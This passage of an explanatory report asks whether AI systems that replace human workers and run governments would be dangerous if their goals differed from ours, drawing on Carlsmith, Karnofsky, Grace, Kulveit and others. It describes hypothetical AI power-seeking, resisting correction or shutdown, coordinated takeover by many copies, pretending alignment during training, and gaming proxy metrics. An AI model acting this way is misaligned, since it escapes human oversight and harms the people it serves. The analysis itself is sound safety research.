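# Would AI systems able to replace human workers and run governments be dangerous if their goals differed from ours?

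## The scenario and what the question asks

The question is conditional on two assumptions. The first is that AI systems have become able to do nearly all paid work, and nearly all the work of government, at least as well and as cheaply as people, which this report calls broad substitution. The second is that firms and states have put these systems to use, perhaps within a few years. The question is then how much it would matter if the systems acted on goals different from human goals. People who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions, so the terms need to be defined carefully.

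*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a strong version of this scenario. In it, cheap, generally intelligent machines could do almost all human work, including scientific research and invention. The exception is work that customers specifically want done by a human, such as making goods "by hand". Early machines might quickly build better ones, and economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom and his co-authors assume all this without arguing that it is likely, and readers who find the assumption mistaken may treat the rest as an intellectual exercise. Their machines are also far more intelligent than humans, which is more than the question requires. Employers would have no practical reason to prefer a person even if AI systems only matched people on quality and price.

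The scenario is easier to grasp office by office. In a company, AI systems would write the software, negotiate with suppliers, set the prices and decide where to invest. The board might still consist of people, who would read summaries that other AI systems had prepared. In a ministry, AI systems would draft the regulations, audit the taxpayers and decide who gets a disability pension. In a courthouse one system would read the file and issue the judgment, and another would hear the appeal. The police would consist mostly of cameras, software that picks which door to knock on, and machines that do the knocking. An army would need few soldiers and possibly few generals. (Nearly all paid work includes physical work, so the scenario requires capable robots as well as clever software.)

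Elections could go on as before in the scenario that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Politicians still make the decisions in name, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the law currently is. Today, as Kulveit and colleagues note, human officials apply the rules with some discretion, and members of the security forces can question or refuse an order. In the scenario, very few of these people still have their jobs.

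### Capability, delegation, speed and goals

Descriptions of this future often combine four things that could each occur without the others. A common example is the paperclip story, which Garfinkel (2018) retells in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* to question it. A factory owner receives a superintelligent machine, gives it the goal of maximizing paperclip production and lets it run. The machine decides that the best plan is to take over all the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and its designers cannot stop it. The story combines a huge jump in capability, an owner who hands over the decisions, a change too fast for anyone to react to, and a goal that leaves out nearly everything the owner cares about.

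Capability is what a system can do, and delegation is giving it authority to decide and act. A system that could judge a burglary case better than any magistrate has no authority over the case until a legislature or court grants it. An agency under pressure to cut costs might also delegate decisions to a system that makes them badly. The ability to replace humans broadly would therefore not by itself put AI systems in charge of anything, though it would create strong reasons to put them there. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to firms that do not, and states that rely on human officials and soldiers to fall behind rival states. A system could also take control without permission, by overcoming human resistance or deceiving people. Much of what worries people about the scenario would not require such a takeover, because the authority would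 already have changed hands legally.

The speed of deployment is a separate question. Deployment is sudden if AI systems broadly replace humans within months or a few years, before institutions have adapted. It is gradual if they take over tasks piece by piece over many years, with weaker systems in wide use first. Speed here is relative to how fast institutions can change, and they change slowly. Bostrom and colleagues observe that sound international norms and policies typically take years or decades to work out and apply.

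A jump in capability need not bring sudden deployment. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk that uses software engineering as its example, divides the path from capability to deployment into four parts. First, the underlying models improve rapidly. Companies then build products on them, such as coding agents, which let programmers use the models' latent ability. Early adopters learn by experience which ways of working hold up. The last part is adaptation, the restructuring of the work itself, which on this account takes decades and has not really begun even in software. If that is right, a ministry could still be staffed by people ten years after a laboratory announces a system able to do every job in it.

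The estimate of decades is open to challenge in this case. Human expertise takes years of training, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that anyone with the computing power can copy an AI system. A system able to do nearly all work could presumably also do much of the restructuring, which no earlier machine could. Still, the distinction between the two speeds holds whatever the estimate, and writers on both sides of it tend to agree about capability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Proponents of these scenarios expect the capability to come but dispute that human control must end suddenly.

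### What it means for goals to differ

A goal here is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not the system has feelings or awareness. An AI system's goals are misaligned if they differ from what the people it works for or affects want. Misalignment is a matter of degree. Kulveit and colleagues likewise define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They apply the word to economies and states as well as machines, and leave aside whether any of these systems is ethical or just.

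Everyday cases of misalignment are easy to construct. Suppose a benefits office installs an AI system and judges it by the number of cases it closes each week. The office wants claimants to get correct decisions promptly, but the closest thing it can count is closed cases. That number is a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but can diverge from it. The system finds that the fastest way to close a difficult case is to demand one more document, wait for the deadline to pass and reject the claim. The weekly figures look excellent, even though nobody in the office wanted wrongful rejections.

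Suppose a landlord with ten thousand flats uses a system to set rents and to choose which tenants to evict. It does exactly what the landlord asks, but the tenants, and perhaps the city, would prefer that it did something else. The system's goals match its owner's and conflict with the public's, so making it more obedient would not help the tenants. The same can be true of a system that does exactly what a government asks. Bostrom and colleagues mention automated security and surveillance systems that could let a regime survive without support from the public or from wider elites, and take a larger share of national output for its members.

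An AI system can also have aims that nobody chose. Developers don't usually write a goal into a modern system as the factory owner does in the paperclip story. Garfinkel describes the usual order as roughly the reverse. Developers first specify a goal or a way of giving feedback, and the system becomes more capable under that direction. He sees this as a reason for some optimism, because training has produced behaviour far too subtle for anyone to specify exactly, such as recognizing faces or flying a helicopter. But training can also produce behaviour the trainers didn't intend. For example, a hospital might train a purchasing system on records from a year of shortages. The system learns from those records to order early and stockpile, which was sensible that year. When the shortages end, it keeps stockpiling at the expense of other hospitals, although no manager asked it to build up reserves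 and no target rewards it for doing so.

The three cases need different remedies. A better measure might fix the problem at the benefits office, and closer testing might fix the one at the hospital, but the tenants need a law or a different landlord.

The phrase "differed from ours" is also difficult, because human beings have no single set of goals for a machine to share. Bostrom and colleagues decline to pick one for their own analysis because states, firms, parties and individuals hold different values and disagree about who should get what. Some people think economic equality is centrally important and others hardly care about it, so an AI system that ran the tax office to suit the first group would be misaligned for the second. Neighbours and foreign countries also have different goals from ours, and that alone does not make them dangerous, so a difference in goals cannot be enough to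 make an AI system dangerous. Any danger must come from the difference together with something else, such as how much power the systems hold and whether people can still correct them.

### Whether it would be bad, and how much to worry now

"Would this be dangerous?" can mean two things. On the conditional reading, it asks how bad things would be if broad substitution arrived and the systems had misaligned goals. The practical reading asks how much the prospect should worry anyone now, and for that the likelihood of the scenario counts as well. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, has compared concern about superintelligent AI to concern about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel takes this to be an argument about timing, that the risks are too far off to be worth work today, and says he does not know what Ng would think if he were standing fifty years further on. An overcrowded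 Mars might be very unpleasant. (Garfinkel himself finds the argument from distance weak, since nobody can be confident about when such systems will come.)

Some arithmetic makes the two readings easier to keep apart. For harm by the sudden route, three things have to happen, and the chances multiply:

P(harm by the sudden route) = P(sudden substitution) × P(misaligned goals go uncorrected, given sudden substitution) × P(serious harm, given both)

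The people and numbers below are invented.

| | Sudden substitution | Misaligned goals go uncorrected, if so | Serious harm, if both | Harm by the sudden route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Carla | 50% | 4% | 50% | 1% |

Anna and Ben agree about what would follow from sudden substitution. Each puts the chance of serious harm in that event at 20% of 50%, or 10%. Ben's final figure is five times Anna's only because he thinks the event is five times as likely. Anna and Carla reach the same final figure but disagree about almost every step. Carla thinks sudden substitution is as likely as not, but expects people to catch and correct nearly all the bad goals. A survey that recorded only final figures would not show this disagreement.

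The product leaves out harm by a gradual route. Suppose Anna also thinks there is a 60% chance that broad substitution comes slowly, and a 5% chance of serious harm if it does. That adds three percentage points to her total risk, three times what the sudden route adds. Someone with a low figure in the table could therefore still be quite concerned.

Real forecasters show a similar pattern, with complications. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise with 22 participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were generalists with strong forecasting records. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The groups were much closer,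 at 40% and 30%, when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes that included major population decline and very low well-being. Because both the period and the outcomes changed at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the convergence.

The groups also disagreed about more than timing. They had different expectations about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the first is purely about timing, so the other three would still divide the groups if broad substitution arrived tomorrow. Discussion did little to close these gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a separate tournament, in which specialists were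 more pessimistic than generalists about AI and four months of argument did not change either side's views much.

### Four positions

Answers to the conditional question fall into four broad positions. Some hold that the danger would be grave, because very capable systems with misaligned goals could leave people unable to correct them. Others, among them Kulveit and colleagues, hold that replacing people is dangerous whatever goals each system has. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even without a takeover. A more hopeful view is that AI would arrive gradually enough for people to find bad goals and correct them, which fits Garfinkel's doubts about sudden jumps in capability. And some think that trade and law could accommodate AI systems with different goals, as they already do people with conflicting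 aims.

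## The case for serious concern

Power helps a planning system reach nearly any goal that takes time and effort, because it brings more resources and lets the system run without interruption. Suppose the benefits office whose AI system earns credit for closed cases replaces it with a much better one that can make plans and predict their results. The new system could close more cases if it had more computing power or if staff stopped reopening old ones, and it would close none if the office switched it off. This would be true even if the system didn't dislike anyone or value its own survival.

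Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls these incentives instrumental, meaning that power is useful for pursuing some other objective. He expects them only in systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion, and that plan using a model of the world accurate enough to show what power over people would achieve. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the people cleaning it, such a system with a bad objective could resist people's efforts to limit the harm, perhaps with more skill than they had.

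An AI system with an incentive to seek power can do little harm without the means to act on it. Carlsmith lists what a system might use to gain power, including money, computing power, security holes in other people's computers, human helpers, political influence, automated factories and weapons. He stresses that all of these have limits, and that a system seeking power may well fail to get it. Replacing human workers with AI across the economy would remove many of these limits in the ordinary course of business. The system that runs a port would already control the cranes, and the one that manages a pension fund would already move the money. Carlsmith notes that an AI system could take control of automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that needs human labour. It could also gain a good deal of power peacefully, by selling things people want.

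Withdrawing the systems would be hard once a country depended on them. Suppose a country discovers that the system scheduling its power stations, hospitals and food deliveries has been pursuing an aim that nobody approved. To switch it off, the country would need people to do the work, but most of those who once did it would have retired or changed trades, and few others would have learned it. Carlsmith describes an easy case of correction, in which a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and a hard one, in which a system has copied itself to so many machines that removing every copy might mean shutting down the internet. Dependence could make removal just as disruptive without any hacking. A country that withdrew its systems would also be at a disadvantage against rivals that kept theirs.

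Giving AI systems authority over government adds to the danger because governments correct so many other failures. Carlsmith expects serious AI accidents to prompt responses such as product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he thinks these could well be enough to avert a catastrophe. But if AI systems ran the government, they would draft the recall order, examine the evidence and hear the manufacturer's appeal. They would also have lawful ways of getting resources that no private system has. For example, a finance ministry's system could propose a tax, and a defence ministry's could move troops.

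An audit office could use different AI systems from the ones it audits. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Developers across the industry share training techniques, and many systems may derive from a very small number of base models, so the auditor and the audited could have the same flaw. (Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build these systems.)

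### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise in a version of this argument, with 2070 as the deadline. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises in the rows above are true. The last column shows the running product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic planning systems of the kind described above | 65% | 65% |
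| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
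| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. The third and fifth premises, each at 40%, lower it most. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and he expected liability, regulation and public anger to discourage firms from deploying systems they could not vouch for. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of all humanity losing power. He also thought that a world where AI systems had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

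These numbers are one careful researcher's estimates from 2021. GPT-3 was one of the AI systems Carlsmith could use as an example at the time, and he did not think its false statements were an early warning of the most worrying kinds of power-seeking. In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

He never put much weight on the original total either. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also give a misleading total. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the product, and they may fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises had come true. A catastrophe could also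 happen even if one of the premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that.

The first two premises mostly don't apply to the conditional question, because in the scenario firms and states have already built the systems and put them to work. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four gives 9.9%, about twice his original total. This figure fits the scenario only loosely, because his systems need to excel at just some tasks that bring power, while systems that broadly replace humans would handle nearly all tasks. He also says that assuming sufficiently advanced systems would raise his estimates. Someone who accepts all his other figures but is sure that the third premise is true would get 24.7%.

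### Numbers instead of superintelligence

Many versions of the argument involve a machine far cleverer than any human, but Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why the systems would try, and considers only what would happen if they did.

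The large number comes from a gap between two costs. Developing an AI system, which researchers call training, takes far more computation than running one copy of the finished system. Karnofsky took rough figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and supposed that the first system able to do a remote worker's job would need 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power that trained the system could then run copies of it for this long:

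10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

Whoever built the system could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could also research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

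The figure depends heavily on its inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of Cotra's report. Using the central estimate and changing nothing else would cut the number of copies to about 32 million. He says that using all of the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his figure, but at a later date. Amodei's more recent estimate reaches a similar scale with a different calculation. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although waiting for physical experiments or slow software could hold them back.

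In Karnofsky's story, companies put the copies to work because it is profitable. The copies do research, trade in financial markets, advise senior managers and operate vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. They behave well apart from scattered incidents, so people give them more to do. Meanwhile, some of them acquire money, human allies and sites where nobody can easily switch them off. They act together only when they have a good chance of winning, much as a discontented population waits until a large uprising looks possible rather than staging small ones that would fail. If readers doubt that software without bodies could be dangerous, Karnofsky suggests they imagine a vast population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

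Critics of the post have questioned several steps, including the assumption that the copies would cooperate. A system that maximizes a landlord's rents and a system that maximizes closed benefit cases have no more in common with each other than either has with people. To conspire, they would have to trust each other, and most techniques that would let one AI system verify another's intentions would also help their owners inspect both. The owners would probably also have other AI systems watching for trouble. This objection is weaker if most of the copies come from one model and share its aims, which is the possibility behind Amodei's worry about common flaws.

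It is also unclear whether anyone could use 300 million new workers within a year. A manager given even a thousand would need to write job descriptions, set up a chain of command and find work for them all. New products need physical prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, which do not speed up in proportion to the number of people thinking about them. Critics also think the scenario understates political conflict. If governments could see such a system coming, they would probably compete for chips, energy and territory for years beforehand, and might use the system for military work first. That would contradict Karnofsky's picture of a company doing commercial research, but it would not be reassuring, because a military programme might build hardened sites with their own power supply, the kind of sites hostile systems would need.

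Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), questions the link between intelligence and power. She argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and a single machine somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to match it. Karnofsky's population of AI systems would be three thousand times as large as the project's workforce, so the comparison does not rule out his scenario. Grace replies that the amount of new thinking matters, and so does how much of it serves the systems' own aims, and that both are open empirical questions. If AI did only a tiny part of the world's thinking at first, people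 would have time to learn how to deal with its attempts to gain power.

A reader commenting on *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the argument that AI would take over becomes more complicated if systems about as good as humans at broad skills exist for several years before far stronger ones. The stronger systems would then arrive in a very different world.

If AI systems have broadly replaced human workers, Karnofsky is right in some of these disputes. Firms would already have found work for the systems, and robots would mine the ore, run the power stations and make replacement parts, so the systems would not need people to keep the electricity on. But the copies still might not share a purpose, and without one their number would not be a threat.

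### How large a difference in goals would matter

All of this assumes that the systems' goals are bad enough to cause conflict with people. Nobody expects a perfect match, so it matters how large a mismatch would cause conflict. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an exact answer for a simple model.

In the model, a person cares about L features of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point increasing one feature means reducing another, and each feature has a minimum level. The person has to act through a machine, which is given a proxy that counts only some of the features. The machine changes the world step by step and eventually raises its proxy score as high as the limits allow.

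If this process settles down, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, the machine could raise its score by taking a little more from that feature and putting the freed resources into one that the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the floor is not always a disaster, but a second theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the condition is that no amount of one good can make up for endless losses of another. Formally, for every level of welfare u, the set of states that resources allow and in which the person does at least that well, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here that means no feature can rise or fall without limit while welfare stays at u or above. When the condition holds, every incomplete proxy eventually brings welfare down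 to any given u or lower, provided that the floor of some omitted feature is low enough. When it fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this is not true.

In a simple example, a regional government divides 12 units of resources among health care, roads and clean water. Welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and having almost none of a good is very bad. The best division is 4 units each, which gives welfare of 3 × ln 4, or 4.16. The government then hands the budget to an AI system whose proxy adds the logarithms for health care and roads but leaves out water. Water cannot fall below 0.1 units, so the system cuts it to that minimum and gives 5.95 units to each of the others. The proxy score rises from 2.77 to 3.57, while welfare falls to 2 × ln 5.95 + ln 0.1, or 1.26.

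Welfare is hard to picture in logarithms, so the last column below shows the evenly divided budget that would leave people equally well off. The middle rows show what happens if the proxy includes clean water but underweights it.

| Weight on water in the proxy | Units of water | Welfare | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.00 | 4.16 | 12.0 |
| Half | 2.40 | 4.01 | 11.4 |
| One tenth | 0.57 | 2.93 | 8.0 |
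| None | 0.10 | 1.26 | 4.6 |

Leaving water out harms people as much as losing more than 60% of the budget. If the floor were 0.01 instead of 0.1, welfare would fall to about −1.02, and lower floors would reduce it further. Halving the weight on water does only as much harm as losing about 5% of the budget.

The loss in this example depends on water being hard to replace. If welfare were the total number of units, it would stay at 12. A loss can also come from limits on how the goods are produced, even when people care only about the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, so each further increase in one requires a larger cut in the others. With 5 of each, the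 sum is 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement and drives the other two to zero would reach about 7.1 of each, and the sum would fall to 14.1.

Grace's objection that small differences need not be catastrophic fits the middle rows of the table. She points out that people's own values differ even after long reflection, so an AI system with values within the human range would be no worse than a stranger in charge. She also doubts that training leaves out whole values. Someone drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. If AI systems learned human values as well as they have learned faces, the errors would be more like giving water half weight than like leaving it out. She accepts one serious exception. If a system understands that it is in training and pretends to have the intended values, its real goals could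 be almost anything.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, restate the case for concern in a form that covers learned goals as well as written ones. They study objectives that score only outcomes, rather than judging actions directly, as happens when a system learns to imitate people. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective of this kind produces a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They measure that information as the number of bits the objective carries about people's true preferences. A company that trains a system on people's choices between outcomes needs at least that many choices.

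Marklund and colleagues set their definition of catastrophe between two outcomes. The first is what happens if a machine acts at random, which is usually very little. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there. The second is what happens if an extremely capable machine pursues a random objective, which could mean rearranging the world into something unrecognizable. In one of their examples, a utility company gives a coding system the software that manages an energy grid. Random changes would probably cause small hiccups at worst, because even getting a change accepted would take considerable skill. The danger comes only with competence, and they prove that limiting competence by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still leaves people better off.

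Grace expects more data to shrink the gap between human and machine goals, while Marklund and colleagues argue that with a sufficiently strong optimizer, no practical amount of data would shrink it enough. Their theorem assumes a system that understands its environment and finds the best possible plan for its objective. Real systems fall short of that by an unknown amount, so the theorem can't be used to predict when, or at what level of capability, the danger begins.

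Both formal results also assume that the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model people can gain from the machine if they update the proxy at regular intervals as conditions change. The regional government could notice after a month that the water supply was failing and add water to the proxy. A wrong objective is much less dangerous while people can still notice the harm and correct the objective. But a system that benefits from keeping its present objective would have a reason to stop them from changing it.

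### Whether systems would push that far

Grace's next objection is that AI systems may not pursue goals so single-mindedly. The argument for danger assumes a maximizer, a system that ranks every possible outcome and always takes the action that scores best. No physical system can do that much computation, and many useful systems might not even approximate it. A household robot could tidy a room by following thousands of small rules about where to move and what to pick up, and nothing in those rules would lead it to look for new ways to get more tidying done. Firms might well prefer such machines. Employers often favour staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's success in unexpected ways, and if maximizers tend to cause expensive surprises, customers have a reason to avoid them.

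Even a determined planner might not find it worthwhile to take over. Grace says she would like some good romance and controlling the universe would probably help a little, but the effort required makes the idea laughable. An AI system trying to raise Amazon's market share might persuade everyone to buy far too much, but war on humanity might never be its best strategy. Many goals also end too soon for taking over to help. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no use for a fortune that would take ten years to build.

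Amodei agrees with part of this. He thinks the classic argument wrongly assumes that AI models concentrate on a single narrow goal. He says his company's researchers have found them far more psychologically complex, with many humanlike motives picked up from human writing. He also rejects the claim that we can deduce from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable. His own argument relies on fewer assumptions. He argues that training produces many kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons, and companies have already observed some of it in tests. Some of that behaviour will be persistent and focused, and some will be destructive. Models also become more consistent over time as they take on longer tasks. Amodei's examples include a model that takes a moral idea to a murderous extreme and one that concludes it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone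 else. Neither model would be seeking power as a means to another goal, so Grace's points about the drawbacks of a takeover apply to them less well.

This version is harder to refute than the classic one, but it predicts less, with no estimate of how often dangerous behaviour would appear or how long it would last. Amodei concludes only that the risk is real and has a measurable probability, and he thinks the odds of overcoming it are good.

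Grace's objections also depend on what work the AI systems do. Machines that follow rules might be enough for cleaning and paperwork, but Marklund and colleagues say the great attraction of very capable AI is that it could do things nobody knows how to do. People who don't know how to cure a cancer can reward a system for curing it only by judging the outcome, and Marklund and colleagues consider that kind of objective dangerous. Some goals would also be long-term, since a system responsible for pensions, flood defences or military planning has to look decades ahead.

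A takeover would also become easier. Grace expects AI systems to be at a disadvantage because they cannot vote, hold property or draw wages, and because people treat them with suspicion. That is a reasonable description of AI systems entering a world that humans run. But if AI systems had replaced many workers and been given wide authority, people would already have handed many of them control of budgets, staff and equipment, even if the law still named a human as the owner. Taking a little more power might then be easy, though taking over the world might still be a poor way to achieve a goal such as selling more groceries. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

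### The comparison with corporations

Her last objection is that the argument proves too much. She replaces "AI system" with "corporation", and most of the argument still sounds plausible. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They can also do far more than any individual, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken control of the future from humans long ago. They do cause serious harm, but few people expect them to end civilization, and many are broadly glad that they exist.

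Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare specifying an AI system's goal to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent must do in every possible situation, which would align the agent perfectly with the employer. Real contracts can't do this, partly because courts often can't verify what happened. They still work because laws, customs and ordinary decency also guide people's behavior. A courier whose contract covers only delivery times still knows not to drive through a crowded playground. An AI system with the same instruction might have none of this guidance unless someone had built it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can connect its instructions to this wider guidance as people do.

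Carlsmith similarly argues that although corporations can outdo individuals at some tasks, they are still limited by human abilities and guided in important ways by human values, and that neither would be true of a corporation with no humans in it. If AI systems replaced most workers, corporations would come close to this. A board of directors might remain, but there would be no engineer to refuse to sign off a dangerous design and no clerk to leak a memo.

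Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are safer because they consist of people. She says anyone who believes this has to include that reason in the argument about AI. The danger would then depend on removing people from organizations as well as on the goals of the machines that replace them.

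## The view that replacing people is itself the danger

If corporations are safer than machines because they consist of people, then replacing those people is itself dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole economies and states, arguing that governments and firms treat people tolerably well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and customers. Widely replacing people with AI would remove that need, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

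Their argument has six claims:

1. People depend on large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to need less human work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
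4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A human letting agent might feel sorry for a tenant and hold the rent down, but software that follows the market would not.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. A rich industry can buy political influence and use it to get richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people become disempowered and may even struggle to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

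Most of the argument depends on the influence people have without trying, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. They say its importance is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can directly test whether it is as important as they claim.

### How the economy would stop depending on people

For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The first figure is a share of income and the second a share of spending, so they can't be added. Wages fund much of consumer spending, which in turn helps pay wages. A café makes coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because some other business needs their work.

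A café chain that replaced its staff with AI would hardly affect this cycle of wages and spending. If nearly every employer did the same, households would lose their main income, and firms would sell to whoever still had money, which might be wealthy owners, governments, or other companies buying chips and electricity. Output could rise the whole time, since GDP includes spending on data centres as well as hospitals.

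Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace workers with AI partly because employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules, social contributions and income tax, and AI systems face few equivalents. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that seem likely to disappear. A student who thinks software will soon translate everything won't spend five years learning Hungarian, so there will be fewer translators even if the software turns out worse than expected.

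A strike works because the employer loses money while the staff stay at home. Dockworkers can close a port for a week, but if the cranes could unload the ships by themselves, a strike would not stop the work, even if it were still legal. People also restrain harmful industries by refusing to work in them, and this too would fail if competent AI workers were available. A boycott depends on how much of a firm's income comes from ordinary customers, so it would weaken as their share of spending fell.

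### What the state would no longer need

Kulveit and colleagues take their history of the state partly from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) similarly argues that industrial countries built the welfare state to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. The state's need for its people is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since many states also pay to care for people who will never be able to work or fight, and most voters seem content with that.

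Some checks on government depend more than others on people being useful. A tax revolt works only if the government needs the money that people withhold. Governments today rely on most people paying without being forced to, because constant coercion would be too expensive. If most revenue came from a few automated companies, millions of households could refuse to pay and revenue would hardly fall.

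A government that needs people to carry out its orders is restrained by the chance that they will refuse. Governments avoid antagonizing the communities that supply their soldiers and police, and individual officers sometimes decline to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both restraints unless somebody built a substitute. A machine designed to reject unlawful orders might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript, but whoever controlled the design would decide what counted as unlawful. An uprising, the last resort, depends on large numbers and on some reluctance among the security forces to shoot. AI surveillance might also let the authorities identify the organizers before a crowd gathered.

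The right to vote doesn't formally depend on usefulness. A person who earns nothing has the same vote as a surgeon, and a government facing an election still has a reason to please both. But votes matter only if officials count them honestly and the losers leave office. When they refuse, people have traditionally relied on strikes, protests and soldiers who disobey orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians would face milder consequences for ignoring voters or cutting back civil liberties, while laws written with AI became too complicated for most people to criticize. They don't claim that governments would abolish elections.

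They make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs and customs have needed people to carry them, so a cult that ruined its members tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such a cult's teachings alive without healthy members, or perhaps without any. These systems could also find more addictive stories or more divisive slogans faster than people learn to resist them.

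### Losing influence with and without losing comfort

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. A retired teacher might have excellent health care and a large flat while nearly all the world's steel and electricity went to projects she neither chose nor understood. The researchers regard this as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's standard of living falls.

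In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop maintaining the networks that bring them food and clean water. Some things, such as virtual worlds to explore, could still be very cheap, even for people who are unable to heat their rooms.

The second outcome requires more to go wrong. AI systems, or the few people who own them, would have to want enough land and energy to price everyone else out, and governments would have to let it happen. Personal judgements of the danger vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction. Carvalho, who describes a similarly grim future, calls it a tail risk.

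### Evidence from oil states

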